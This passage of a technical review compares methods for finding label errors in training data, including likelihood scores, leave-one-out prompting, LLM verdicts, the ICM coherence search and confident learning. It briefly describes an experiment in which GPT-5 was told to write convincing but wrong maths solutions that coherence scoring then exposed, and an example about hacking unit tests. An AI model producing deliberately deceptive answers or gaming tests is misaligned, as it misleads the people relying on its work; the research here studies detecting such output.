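They fine-tuned T5 language models of four sizes on each dataset and recorded the probability of every answer token after each pass through the data. They used these probabilities to compute four scores: perplexity, the average token probability, the lowest token probability, and the average margin between each token and the most likely alternative. Average probability did best overall at every model size, with perplexity second. The other two performed close to chance on average.

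Average probability and perplexity can disagree because perplexity is very sensitive to a single improbable token. Suppose one answer has nine tokens with probability 0.9 and one, perhaps an unusual name, with probability 0.0001. Another has ten tokens with probability 0.4. The first has the higher perplexity (2.8 against 2.5), which makes it look more suspicious. But it also has the higher average probability (0.81 against 0.4), which makes it look less suspicious. Names and rare words are common in correct answers, which may explain why average probability worked better.

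The gain over a random ranking depended heavily on where the errors came from. In the first dataset, the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, for example by swapping answers between requests or leaving answers blank. The best score reached an average precision of 0.84, against 0.50 for a random ranking. In the second, reviewers had corrected real errors while the dataset was being built, and the best score reached 0.48, against 0.35 for a random ranking. On Alpaca, the figures were 0.55 and 0.45. An auditor of real instruction data should expect results closer to those on the second dataset and Alpaca.

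Results also varied by type of error. On Alpaca, average probability helped find factual and arithmetic mistakes (0.56 against 0.30 for guessing) and requests that left out necessary information (0.72 against 0.48). It was barely better than guessing at finding stray or duplicated text (0.50 against 0.48). The samples were small, with only 13 or 14 errors in some categories.

In the second dataset, the mistakes often affected a whole task, such as one in which the "yes" and "no" answers were reversed. Ranking the tasks by the combined scores of their examples gave an average precision of 0.69. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.48 for single examples, because the two rankings contain different shares of errors. But the 0.69 result suggests that likelihood scores can still help find a repeated mistake when it is confined to one part of a varied dataset.

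### Models that have already learned the labels

The T5 models in Donkii were trained on the answers they scored. This can hide errors, because a model trained for long enough learns to predict wrong labels too. Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging scores over all of training. Using only the final model's scores lowered average precision by 1 to 4 points.

Longer training can almost eliminate a model's disagreement with wrong labels. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on a dataset in which people had mislabelled 39.4% of the pictures. After two passes through the data, the model disagreed with 39.5% of the labels, so counting disagreements estimated the error rate almost exactly. After 40 passes, it disagreed with only 0.6%. Across their noisiest sets of human labels, the AUROC of the loss fell to between 0.73 and 0.76 once the models had learned the wrong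 labels.

Chong and colleagues avoided this by scoring only examples outside the training data. Leave-one-out scoring also avoids it, unless the dataset was in the model's pretraining data. A base model that has memorised IMDB with its labels could assign a high probability to a wrong label. Nahum and colleagues raise the same concern about verdicts, since a model that had memorised a dataset would repeat its errors instead of exposing them.

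### No score wins everywhere

George and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing ten detection methods on 19 text and tabular datasets and training about three million models. Their classifiers were linear models and boosted decision trees, so the results are weak evidence about language models. The most consistent method was AGRA, which checks whether an example would push the model in a different direction from the other examples during training. Its results overlapped heavily with those of other methods, and the best method varied between datasets.

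*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues) compared four detectors on images, text, tables and time series, using artificial errors. SimiFeat, which compares each label with those of similar examples, ranked first overall, and confident learning ranked last. Errors unrelated to an example's content were easier to find than errors that depended on it, but not in every case. With uniformly random errors, SimiFeat's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was about 78 on both IMDB and a set of tweets labelled for hate speech. When the chance of an error depended on the true class, it was 95 on IMDB and 70 on the tweets.

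Ranking label errors well doesn't guarantee a better model after cleaning. George and colleagues found only a mild correlation between how well a method ranked errors and how well a classifier performed after training on the examples that method kept. One reason may be that most methods removed too many examples of the rarer classes.

They also found that when they chose the cutoff by testing on held-out data with the same kinds of errors, the best setting was usually to remove nothing, because a model scored better on that data if it reproduced the mistakes. Filtering usually helped when they used a clean validation set instead. An auditor who wants to delete examples automatically therefore needs some labels that people have carefully checked.

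### Asking models for a verdict

Nahum and colleagues asked GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B whether a text was factually consistent with a source. The prompts contained no examples and called for an answer of "0" or "1". The researchers gave each model four differently worded prompts and averaged the probability of each answer over all the models and prompts. The result is a likelihood score, but it depends on how the models interpret "factually consistent" rather than on a pattern learned from the dataset's labels.

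The experts who reread the disputed examples were two of the researchers. They did not see the dataset's label or the ensemble's. The table covers 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE, a collection for testing factual consistency.

| Dataset | Task | Ensemble disagreed with label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
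| VitaminC | fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The precision of flagging every disagreement is the last column divided by the one before it. It ranges from 28% on PAWS to 62% on BEGIN, and is about 46% over all four datasets. Precision rose with the ensemble's confidence, reaching over two thirds when confidence was above 95%. Adding models and prompts improved detection and made it more stable.

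The study also compared the consistency of different annotators using Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement among the three crowd workers per example was 0.07. The two experts reached 0.49 on the disputed examples, and 0.85 after discussing them. Across its four prompts on disputed examples, GPT-4 reached 0.57 and PaLM 2 reached 0.70. The models' scores measure only how consistently each model answers differently worded prompts, and a model can be consistently wrong. The crowd workers had minimal qualifications, so the comparison may not apply to trained annotators.

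Correcting the test labels changed the models' measured performance considerably. GPT-4's AUROC on the consistency task rose from 0.81 to 0.93, moving it from third place to first among nine models. A DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the original labels fell from 0.84 to 0.80, and from second place to eighth. It may have learned some of the errors that the experts removed.

The design favours the language models, though. The experts reread only disputed labels, and there were only two possible answers, so every correction changed a label to the ensemble's answer. The corrections are still informative because the experts judged blind, but the rise in GPT-4's score is probably somewhat too large.

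### In-context scores, fine-tuned loss and verdicts on the same data

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare all three on one dataset. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), for example, compares two methods that rely on trained classifiers, using three Russian datasets. Two other studies cover part of the question.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model's probabilities with GPT-4's verdicts on VariErr, a set of 500 sentence pairs whose annotators later reviewed their own reasons. Ranking labels by their average probability during the training of DistilRoBERTa, a small model, gave an average precision of 0.23, against 0.15 for a random ranking. GPT-4's verdicts gave 0.31. GPT-4's top 100 labels contained 46 errors and DistilRoBERTa's about 24, while ranking by the other annotators' judgements found 47. But GPT-4 was also given the annotators'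 explanations, and DistilRoBERTa was not, so the gap can't be attributed to the scoring method alone.

The fine-tuned probabilities still helped when combined with annotator counts. Ranking labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them gave an average precision of 0.41. Breaking ties with the fine-tuned probabilities raised this to 0.50, while breaking them with GPT-4's verdicts raised it to 0.47. The two kinds of score were only weakly correlated, so they seem to pick out different labels.

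*Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of in-context checking, using subjective labels such as the emotions in a tweet. The prompt contained labelled examples, including the text under review with its recorded label, and asked the model to label that text again. The model could simply copy the label, so a failure to copy it suggested that the label was very implausible. Leave-one-out scoring instead hides the recorded label from the model.

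They compared this with a direct verdict, in which the prompt showed texts with labels marked reasonable or unreasonable and asked about a new pair. On a set of tweets labelled with emotions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B copied most of the real labels and rejected most of the random ones, while smaller models tended to copy whatever label they saw. With direct verdicts, only GPT-4o mini separated real labels from random ones well, because GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B rejected too many real labels. The test supports the idea that a prompt with examples can elicit useful judgements about labels. However, it used generated answers instead of log-likelihoods, and its known errors were random labels, which are easy to detect.

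Detection improves with a model's ability at the task, so in-context scores from a strong current base model may well beat the loss of a fine-tuned DeBERTa on tasks that the base model can do from a prompt. Fine-tuning will probably still work better when a dataset follows unusual rules that take many examples to learn, as the medical advice dataset does. A model asked whether labels are correct, but not told those rules, could flag many correct labels.

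When annotators repeat a mistake, the advantage probably reverses. A model fine-tuned on thousands of examples of the mistake is likely to learn it, while a verdict given without examples does not depend on the dataset's labels. In-context scores should fall in between, depending on how many faulty labels are in the prompt. The two versions of TweetNLP would be a good test of this, since they contain known human errors of both kinds and one base model could produce all three scores.

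## How are contradictions across a whole dataset found?

Suppose one group of annotators labels "traveling salesman problem" as a task, while another labels it as a method. A model can help find such a conflict by predicting some of the labels from the rest.

### Do two parts of a dataset predict each other?

The travelling salesman example comes from SciERC, a set of sentences about AI research in which annotators marked terms by type. In *Validating Label Consistency in NER Data Annotation*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2021) suspected that the test set had been labelled by different rules from the training set. They reasoned that if annotators labelled both parts consistently, a model should predict training-set labels about equally well whether it learns from other training sentences or from test sentences.

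To check this, they drew three separate samples of 550 sentences from the training set and held one out for testing. A model that learned from the other two samples did best. A model that started with the original test set did worst early in training, and one that reached the original test set later in training stopped improving at that point. Two other datasets showed no such gap.

A gap like this could come from wrong labels or from test sentences that cover other topics. Zeng and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by repeating the comparison with corrected labels. Five annotators had agreed unanimously that 147 test sentences, or 26.7%, contained mistakes. These sentences made the model worse with their original labels but were about as useful as training data once corrected. They found the same pattern in CoNLL-2003, where earlier work had identified mistakes in 5.4% of the test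 set.

The comparison shows that two parts of a dataset disagree, but not which sentences are responsible or which part follows the intended rules. It also relies on trained models. An auditor could try a version with prompts, scoring annotator A's labels first with annotator B's examples in the context and then with other examples from A. Zeng and colleagues' results don't show how well that would work.

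### Mutual predictability and logical rules

Comparing parts helps when the disagreement follows a known split, such as two annotators or two batches. To find contradictions scattered through a dataset, an auditor has to compare each label with all the rest. Wen and colleagues do this with mutual predictability, the sum of the leave-one-out scores:

P(D) = Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples).

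The sum is high when the labels in dataset D follow a single pattern that the model recognises. A wrong label can lower the sum because it is hard to predict and because its presence in the prompt makes the labels of similar examples harder to predict.

However, a dataset with the same label everywhere also scores high, because the model expects the label to repeat almost regardless of the text. Wen and colleagues therefore also count logical contradictions:

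I(D) = Σ_i Σ_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j),

where c is 1 if the labels of examples i and j contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The rules are simple: two different answers to one problem can't both be correct, and two responses can't each be better than the other. The full score is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D),

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements, each of which needs a label of True or False:

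1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without solving the problem. Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented.

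| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | Pattern | Probability of each label given the other three | P(D) | I(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | the usual meaning of "harmless" | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
| True, False, True, False | the reverse of that meaning | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 |
| False, True, True, False | no single pattern | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 |
| True, True, True, True | the same label everywhere | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 |

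The last row has the highest mutual predictability, but it also has two contradictory pairs, and the double sum counts each pair twice. With α = 1, these contradictions lower its total to −4.21, well below the first row's −0.42.

But Wen and colleagues normally start with α = 50. At that weight the first row scores −21.1 and the last −14.3, so the contradictory labels again score best. A contradictory pair then lowers the score only as much as a drop of 0.04 in log-likelihood does. This may be why they found that maximising U(D) alone still left many contradictions, and why their algorithm repairs contradictions directly.

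The rules matter more for some datasets than for others. When Wen and colleagues removed them on Alpaca, here a set of paired responses to user requests, the search almost always gave every example the same label. On TruthfulQA, a set of answers to questions that people often get wrong, this rarely happened and accuracy fell only moderately. The rules also don't exclude every bad labelling. For example, marking every solution to a mathematics problem as wrong doesn't break the rule that two different answers can't both be right.

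An auditor can apply such rules without a language model, but must check that they fit the data. For example, the rules should treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, and should allow ties between responses if the dataset does.

### How ICM searches for labels

A dataset with 100 True-or-False labels has about 10³⁰ possible labellings, far too many to score. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for a good one step by step:

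1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another example, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabelled examples that share a logical rule with a labelled one have a much higher chance of being next.
3. It proposes the label that the model finds most probable given all the other current labels.
4. If the proposal contradicts an existing label, it compares the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and chooses the one with the highest U(D).
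5. It keeps the result if U(D) has risen. If U(D) has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the result with probability exp(Δ/T).

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. T, the temperature, falls as the search continues. This way of accepting some bad steps comes from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that explores freely at first and becomes more selective later. With Wen and colleagues' settings, the algorithm has a 61% chance of accepting a 5-point drop at the first step and about a 6% chance at the hundredth.

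Repairing contradictions before deciding whether to keep a label prevents a common failure. If the search has wrongly marked one answer to a problem as correct and then reaches the right answer, it might reject the new label for conflicting with the old one unless the algorithm can change the old label first.

When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, since later steps could correct them. But when the search started with a label on every example, and those labels were random or came from a model that had seen no examples, it often got stuck with poor labels.

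### From labelling to auditing

Wen and colleagues designed ICM to label data without human supervision, so it doesn't use a dataset's existing labels. To adapt it for finding errors, an auditor would start from those labels, compute each leave-one-out score and list every broken rule. The search would then propose label changes, and a person would review them, beginning with those that raised U(D) the most.

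Because this version starts with a label on every example, it can get stuck on errors that similar examples share. Suppose the dataset contains the kitchen-knife request in two slightly different wordings, both labeled harmful. With one copy in the prompt, the model might give "harmful" a probability of 0.7 for the other. ICM proposes the most probable label, so it would keep "harmful". But changing both labels to "harmless" might raise the probability of each label to 0.98, and the pair's contribution to P(D) would then rise from −0.71 to −0.04. To find such errors, the auditor would need to leave similar examples out of the prompt together, or try changing their labels as a group.

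The search can also change too much. Each change it accepts becomes context for later decisions, so one mistake can lead to others. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes a similar risk with Docta, a tool that corrects labels using neighbouring examples and may spread wrong labels when the data is very noisy. That evidence isn't about in-context scores, but it is a good reason to treat the changes as suggestions and to leave human-checked labels unchanged.

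No published study appears to have run ICM on a dataset's existing labels and counted the errors it found. In the nearest test, from *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM with the base model Llama 3.1 70B to infer how most people in each of 13 countries would answer survey questions. For the three countries with the worst results, they took the inferred label with the lowest log-likelihood given the others, replaced it with the real survey answer, and ran the search again with that answer fixed. They did this once in each of four splits of the data. For comparison, they replaced labels chosen at random, and labels on questions where a model with a few examples in its prompt was least confident.

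| Country | Measure | Least predictable label | Least confident prediction | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | accuracy of the labels | 90% | 83% | 77% |
| Britain | accuracy on new questions | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | accuracy of the labels | 75% | 72% | 81% |
| Indonesia | accuracy on new questions | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Nigeria | accuracy of the labels | 92% | 61% | 79% |
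| Nigeria | accuracy on new questions | 70% | 37% | 42% |

Choosing the least predictable label worked best on every measure except the accuracy of Indonesia's labels, where random choice did better. This supports having a person check labels with low leave-one-out scores first. But the experiment used four human answers per country and a single random seed, and the extra answers made no significant difference in the other ten countries. It also measured accuracy after the second search rather than precision, the share of selected labels that were wrong.

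### How good are the labels that ICM finds?

Wen and colleagues tested ICM's labels by fine-tuning Llama 3 models on them and measuring accuracy on new examples. On two datasets, they compared this with training on golden labels, which the benchmark treats as correct. On Alpaca, they compared it with training on human annotators' labels. They also tried labels from GPT-4o, taking the majority of ten answers for each example.

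| Dataset | Task | ICM labels | Golden or human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | is this answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% |
| GSM8K | is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |

The Alpaca result is the most interesting for an audit because it suggests that a search for coherent labels might correct some individual annotators' mistakes. Each training pair had a label from only one person, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four. ICM's labels led to slightly better agreement with the majority than the single annotators' labels did.

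However, these figures describe models trained on the labels, and a model can perform well even when many of the labels it learned from are wrong. Mahbub and colleagues found that in prompts about national opinion, ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy and the real survey labels gave 71.2%, even though 11% to 28% of ICM's labels were wrong, depending on the country.

How the errors are distributed also matters. Wen and colleagues built sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. ICM's labels worked substantially better as prompt examples on every dataset. Mahbub and colleagues ran the same comparison with six models on four datasets, and ICM's labels did better in 23 of the 24 cases. They report a difference of roughly eight points on national opinion, although their results for the separate splits average 4.7.

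This is probably because ICM's errors follow a pattern. A model that has learned a common misconception will label several related answers in line with it, and those labels then predict each other. Random errors break the pattern and lower mutual predictability. An audit with the same model would therefore tend to miss the kind of error ICM makes. High mutual predictability shows that the labels agree with one another and with the model's predictions, but they may still be wrong.

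Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. The model received no hint of this preference, and ICM's labels led to accuracy no better than guessing. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, lists this as one of ICM's two main limits, along with long inputs.

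Unlike in this test, the prompt in an audit would include the recorded labels, so the model might notice that the preferred poems all mention the sun. The search could still lose this rule. If the model started changing labels to fit its own idea of a good poem, each change would weaken the evidence for the rule. A company with unusual labelling policies would face the same risk.

### How much does the search itself contribute?

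Shrivastava and colleagues tested which components of ICM produce its results. Prompting with randomly labelled examples gave much of the benefit. They recovered most of the rest by repeatedly putting the model's own predictions back into its prompt. The model first labelled some examples with no labelled examples in its prompt. Those predictions supplied the labels for prompts with 8 examples, and the resulting predictions supplied the labels for prompts with 128. After each round, they enforced the logical rules by keeping the most confident answer and changing any label that contradicted it.

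This procedure recovered 83% to 100% of the accuracy gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many golden labels. When the researchers fine-tuned models instead, it recovered 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. They did not optimise mutual predictability directly, but they point out that repeated prediction may raise it anyway, because the model chooses each new label to fit the existing ones.

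Wen and colleagues regard mutual predictability as the most important part of their method. In the comments on their forum post, a researcher who supervised follow-up experiments expressed growing doubt about this, and another who was replicating the work found that logical consistency mattered much more. An auditor could therefore start with the simpler procedure, which also needs far less compute, and reread the examples where its final predictions differ from the recorded labels. Like ICM, it hasn't been tested for this purpose.

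The replication also showed that some of the benchmarks are poor tests of label quality. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a percentage point of prompts with golden labels, so doing well on Alpaca is little evidence that a method finds good labels. GSM8K is more informative, because golden labels reached about 68% and random labels at most about 61%.

TruthfulQA has a more serious problem, because its consistency rules in ICM's code depend on the true labels. Two answers to the same question must get the same label if their true labels match, and opposite labels if they don't. For example, the dataset labels London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong answers to a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, so the rule forces them to be all true or all false. A model that can recognize London as a capital can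 then reject Saint Petersburg without any information about that city. The four answers also obviously contradict each other, which makes "all true" even less probable.

Some of ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA may therefore come from this leak. In an audit, the rules should come from the texts or the structure of the data, because rules that depend on the recorded labels could spread the errors the auditor is looking for to other examples.

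Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On a task of guessing the gender of blog authors, accuracy reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. They confirmed with Wen and colleagues that their settings matched the paper's, and other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but an auditor would need a set of checked labels to find the peak or notice the drop.

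Some evidence suggests that the algorithm can work reliably. One of ICM's developers reproduced the original findings with a different model and separate code. Mahbub and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the original, also used it successfully. They ran each search from several random starts and kept the labels with the highest score.

Dataset size also matters. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained around 10 percentage points. Their simple methods mostly gained less or nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. They did not test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that the model learns something new from a large set of correct labels, whereas labels from its own predictions only bring out what it has already learned.

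All these experiments used roughly balanced datasets in which truth was the most prominent difference between examples. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) found that related methods do considerably worse when those conditions don't hold.

### Mutual predictability and joint likelihood

Why should labels that predict each other tend to be correct? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theoretical answer. They define the coherence of a set of labels as

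χ(D) = Σ log₂ P(y_i | x_i, the labelled examples before i).

This sum differs from mutual predictability only in that the model predicts each label from the examples before it instead of from all the others. By the chain rule of probability, the sum is the logarithm of the joint likelihood, the probability of all the labels together. Without the minus sign, it is also the number of bits needed to write the labels down using the model's predictions. Labels that follow a rule the model has learned need few bits, while an unexpected label with a probability of 0.04 needs 4.64.

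Mutual predictability and coherence can disagree about repeated errors. Suppose a dataset contains the same kitchen-knife request twice, and the model assigns a probability of 0.96 to both copies being labelled "harmless", 0.04 to both being labelled "harmful", and 0 to the labels differing. If both are labelled "harmful", each label perfectly predicts the other, so the error doesn't lower mutual predictability. It does lower coherence, which is −4.64 bits for two "harmful" labels and −0.06 bits for two "harmless" ones, because the first label is predicted without seeing the second. Coherence may therefore be the better measure for datasets with many near-duplicates.

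The two measures should usually agree in a large and varied dataset. Once the prompt holds enough examples, adding more hardly changes the prediction, so including the later examples makes little difference. Qiu and colleagues compare mutual predictability to pseudo-likelihood, which statisticians use when the joint likelihood is too hard to compute.

In theory, coherence doesn't depend on the order of the examples. But real language models follow the chain rule only approximately, and Qiu and colleagues note that nobody has established how large the error is. An auditor would do well to average coherence over several orders.

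Qiu and colleagues' main theorem applies when only some labels are known. It covers methods that choose labels by balancing agreement with the known ones against the number of bits needed to describe the whole set. Among these methods, the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring the bits with the model closest to the process that produced the data. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available choice. The guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy, and they stress that a method with the best lower bound isn't necessarily the best in practice. They did not compare their method with other kinds of regularisation, and the theorem doesn't cover finding errors in existing labels.

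According to the theory, the search works only if the true labels, as a set, are more coherent under the model than a typical set of the model's answers, though they don't all have to be the most probable answers. Otherwise, the search may return labels that are coherent but false.

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that coherence can move a model away from the most common pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, then repeatedly rewrote each answer with the other answers in its prompt. The emotional answers stayed much the same, while the scientific ones drifted towards the emotional style. An explanation of photosynthesis eventually described "a sacred invitation". The researchers chose a setup in which the effect was especially clear, and the change was in style rather than correctness.

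Another of their experiments comes closer to auditing. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and also deceptive ones that it was told to make incorrect but convincing. The researchers grouped the solutions into collections of about five on related topics and scored them with Qwen3-0.6B, a model too small to follow the mathematics. When it scored each solution separately, the deceptive ones had higher log-likelihoods than the honest ones. The researchers then measured how much the solutions in a collection helped to predict one another:

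gain = coherence of the collection − Σ log₂ P(each solution on its own).

Honest collections had larger gains. Subtracting the separate scores removes much of the effect of each solution's fluency or familiarity, similar to what the null prompt does in in-context PVI.

This evidence comes directly from in-context likelihood and suggests that comparing examples can expose false answers that look plausible individually. But each collection was either entirely honest or entirely deceptive, and the errors were deliberate. An auditor more often has to find one accidental mistake among many correct answers, and a single mistake would change the collection's total much less.

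## What does confident learning add?

Leave-one-out scores rank labels by how suspicious they look, but they don't show how many labels are wrong or how far down the list an auditor should read. Confident learning estimates both from a table of label probabilities. It also estimates the direction of the mistakes, such as how often annotators label unsafe requests as safe. In *Confident Learning* (2019), Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang built the method from several earlier ideas and released it as a software package, cleanlab. According to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), the method can't be reduced to one score per example because it uses the whole dataset to decide which examples to flag before ranking them.

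All the tests of confident learning in this section used trained classifiers. In-context probabilities could take their place, but that combination is untested.

### From probabilities to an error rate

The method needs the recorded labels and, for each example, a model's probability for every permitted label. The model must not have trained on that example, because it could have memorised the label. Northcutt and colleagues usually get these probabilities by four-fold cross-validation. They split the dataset into four parts, train a classifier on three and use it to predict the fourth, then repeat this until every part has predictions.

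The next step is to compute a threshold for each class. An example's self-confidence is the probability of its recorded label, and the threshold is the average self-confidence of the examples with that label:

t_j = average of P(j | x) over all examples labelled j.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 requests to a chatbot, 800 labelled safe and 200 labelled unsafe, and the thresholds are 0.8 for "safe" and 0.7 for "unsafe". For one request labelled safe, the classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 and "safe" a probability of 0.1. Only the probability for "unsafe" is above its threshold, so the method counts the request as labelled safe but really unsafe.

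A request with a probability of 0.65 for "unsafe" passes neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count. If an example passes more than one threshold, the method chooses the most probable of those labels. The resulting table is called the confident joint. The counts here are invented:

| Recorded label | Counted as safe | Counted as unsafe | Not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
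| safe | 540 | 60 | 200 | 800 |
| unsafe | 6 | 114 | 80 | 200 |

The suspected errors are the 60 and the 6 requests off the table's diagonal. To estimate the number of errors in the whole dataset, the method scales each row up to the total number of requests with that label. Of the 600 counted requests labelled safe, 10% look unsafe, which gives an estimated 80 errors among all 800 requests labelled safe. Of the 120 counted requests labelled unsafe, 5% look safe, which gives an estimated 10 errors among all 200 labelled unsafe. The estimated total is 90 wrong labels, or 9% of the dataset.

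The same figures show how often annotators mislabel each kind of request. The dataset would contain 80 + 190 = 270 truly unsafe requests, and annotators labelled 80 of them, or 30%, as safe. They labelled only 10 of the 730 truly safe requests, or 1.4%, as unsafe. Someone training a safety filter would want to know about this difference, which the overall error rate of 9% doesn't show.

By default, the method removes the 66 examples counted off the diagonal. An auditor can instead use the estimate of 90 and remove the 80 "safe" examples and 10 "unsafe" examples with the lowest self-confidence. With more than two classes, an auditor can also remove, for each pair of classes, the examples whose probabilities most favour the other label, or remove only the examples that both this rule and the self-confidence rule select. Northcutt and colleagues prefer the default because their theorem covers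 it. They order the flagged examples for review by the margin, computed from probabilities instead of logarithms.

The confident joint can also expose classes that overlap. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it contained 645 images labelled "projectile" that looked like missiles and 433 labelled "missile" that looked like projectiles. It also revealed two classes with the same name, "maillot". Rechecking individual images would not fix such problems, because the class definitions make the labels contradict each other. When Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 of the images that one of their rules had flagged, 58% had a wrong label, overlapping classes or more than one valid label.

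### Why each class has its own threshold

Models tend to give a rare label lower probabilities than a common one, even when the rare label is right. Suppose few requests are unsafe, and the average self-confidence is 0.95 for "safe" and 0.40 for "unsafe". A single cut-off of 0.5 would flag many correct "unsafe" labels, since 0.40 is typical for that label. It would also miss an unsafe request labelled "safe" if the model gave "safe" a probability of 0.55 and "unsafe" 0.45.

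Class thresholds correct both mistakes. The mislabelled request now counts as an error because its probability for "unsafe", 0.45, is above that class's threshold of 0.40. A correctly labelled unsafe request with a probability of 0.35 for "unsafe" does not, because its probability for "safe", 0.65, is well below the "safe" threshold of 0.95. Thresholds also help when a classifier is overconfident about one class, since the threshold for that class rises with its probabilities.

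Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on an unbalanced set of Amazon reviews, in which 79% had five stars, 12% had three and 9% had one. Removing the flagged reviews and training a simple classifier on the rest for 50 passes raised its accuracy from 84.4% to 90.1%. Flagging every review whose label differed from the most probable prediction raised it to 90.0%, so the class thresholds added only 0.1 percentage points. After five passes, they added 1.2 points, with accuracy at 86.4% with the thresholds and 85.2% without them.

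The test also favoured every version of the method. The original reviews had an estimated error rate below 4%, so cleaning them could bring little improvement. The researchers therefore built a training set with about 24% errors by adding 244,000 reviews that confident learning had already flagged. Some of the flags were wrong because the classifier misclassified sarcastic reviews. For example, it predicted five stars for "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b".

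### What the theorem requires

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the default rule finds exactly the wrong labels, and that its estimated error rates are correct apart from rounding, if the following conditions hold:

- Every example has one true label, which is among the permitted labels.
- The chance of a mistake depends only on the true class and not on the individual example. Annotators would have to mislabel a blatantly unsafe request as often as a borderline one.
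- Each label is more common among the examples it fits than among the examples of any other class.
- No example passes two thresholds, and the classifier's errors never move a probability across a threshold.

The last condition is strict, and a small error in a predicted probability can violate it. In theory, the ideal classifier predicts the label that annotators would record, including their mistakes. If they label 30% of unsafe requests as safe, it gives every unsafe request a probability of 0.70 for "unsafe", however obvious the danger. With the estimated rates in the example above, the ideal threshold for "unsafe" would be about 0.67. If a classifier gave one of these requests a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.70, the request would fall below the threshold and the guarantee would no longer hold.

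Even when errors depend only on the class, real classifiers don't match the theorem's result. Northcutt and colleagues changed labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at random rates for each pair of classes. With 20% of the labels wrong, the default rule found 86% to 88% of the errors at a precision of 67% to 70%. With 40% wrong, it found 84% to 91% at a precision of 77% to 78%. These are strong results, but roughly a quarter to a third of the flags were false alarms.

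Human errors, like those in TweetNLP, also break the second condition, because they are concentrated on difficult examples.

### Replacing the classifier with a prompt

A leave-one-out prompt omits the label of the example it scores, so it can supply the out-of-sample probabilities that confident learning needs. The auditor has to keep the normalised probability of every permitted label, not just that of the recorded one. The thresholds, counts and scaling then work as before.

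Using in-context scores would save the four rounds of training. In Northcutt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, cross-validation took about an hour and finding the errors took less than a minute, so an auditor who has already computed in-context scores could estimate the error rate with almost no extra computation. Prompting may also suit small datasets. With 200 labelled requests, each cross-validated classifier would train on only 150, while a base model has already learned a good deal about dangerous requests. However, prompting requires at least one long prompt for each example.

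Prompting also changes what the probabilities mean. A classifier trained on thousands of labels learns how annotators label, including their mistakes, which is what the theorem assumes. A base model also draws on its pretraining, which could help it detect mistakes that many annotators share. But the off-diagonal counts would then measure how often the model's predictions differ from the dataset's labels, which may not match the annotators' error rate. If a company's policy is to label all questions about knives unsafe, confident learning might estimate a high error rate for that class even though the annotators followed the policy perfectly.

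Class thresholds offset most of a prompting bias that stays the same across prompts. For example, if a model always gives the token "1" too much probability, the threshold for that label rises too. A bias that changes from one prompt to the next is more serious because class thresholds cannot remove it, so the auditor should use the same context for many examples or average over several contexts. Confident learning also requires out-of-sample probabilities, and near-duplicates in the prompt or a dataset memorised in pretraining violate this requirement.

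A different problem is that the method can miss errors when the model is very confident. The model gave "harmless" a probability of 0.96 for the kitchen-knife request, which was wrongly labelled harmful. If the average self-confidence for "harmless" were 0.97, the method would not count the request as an error.

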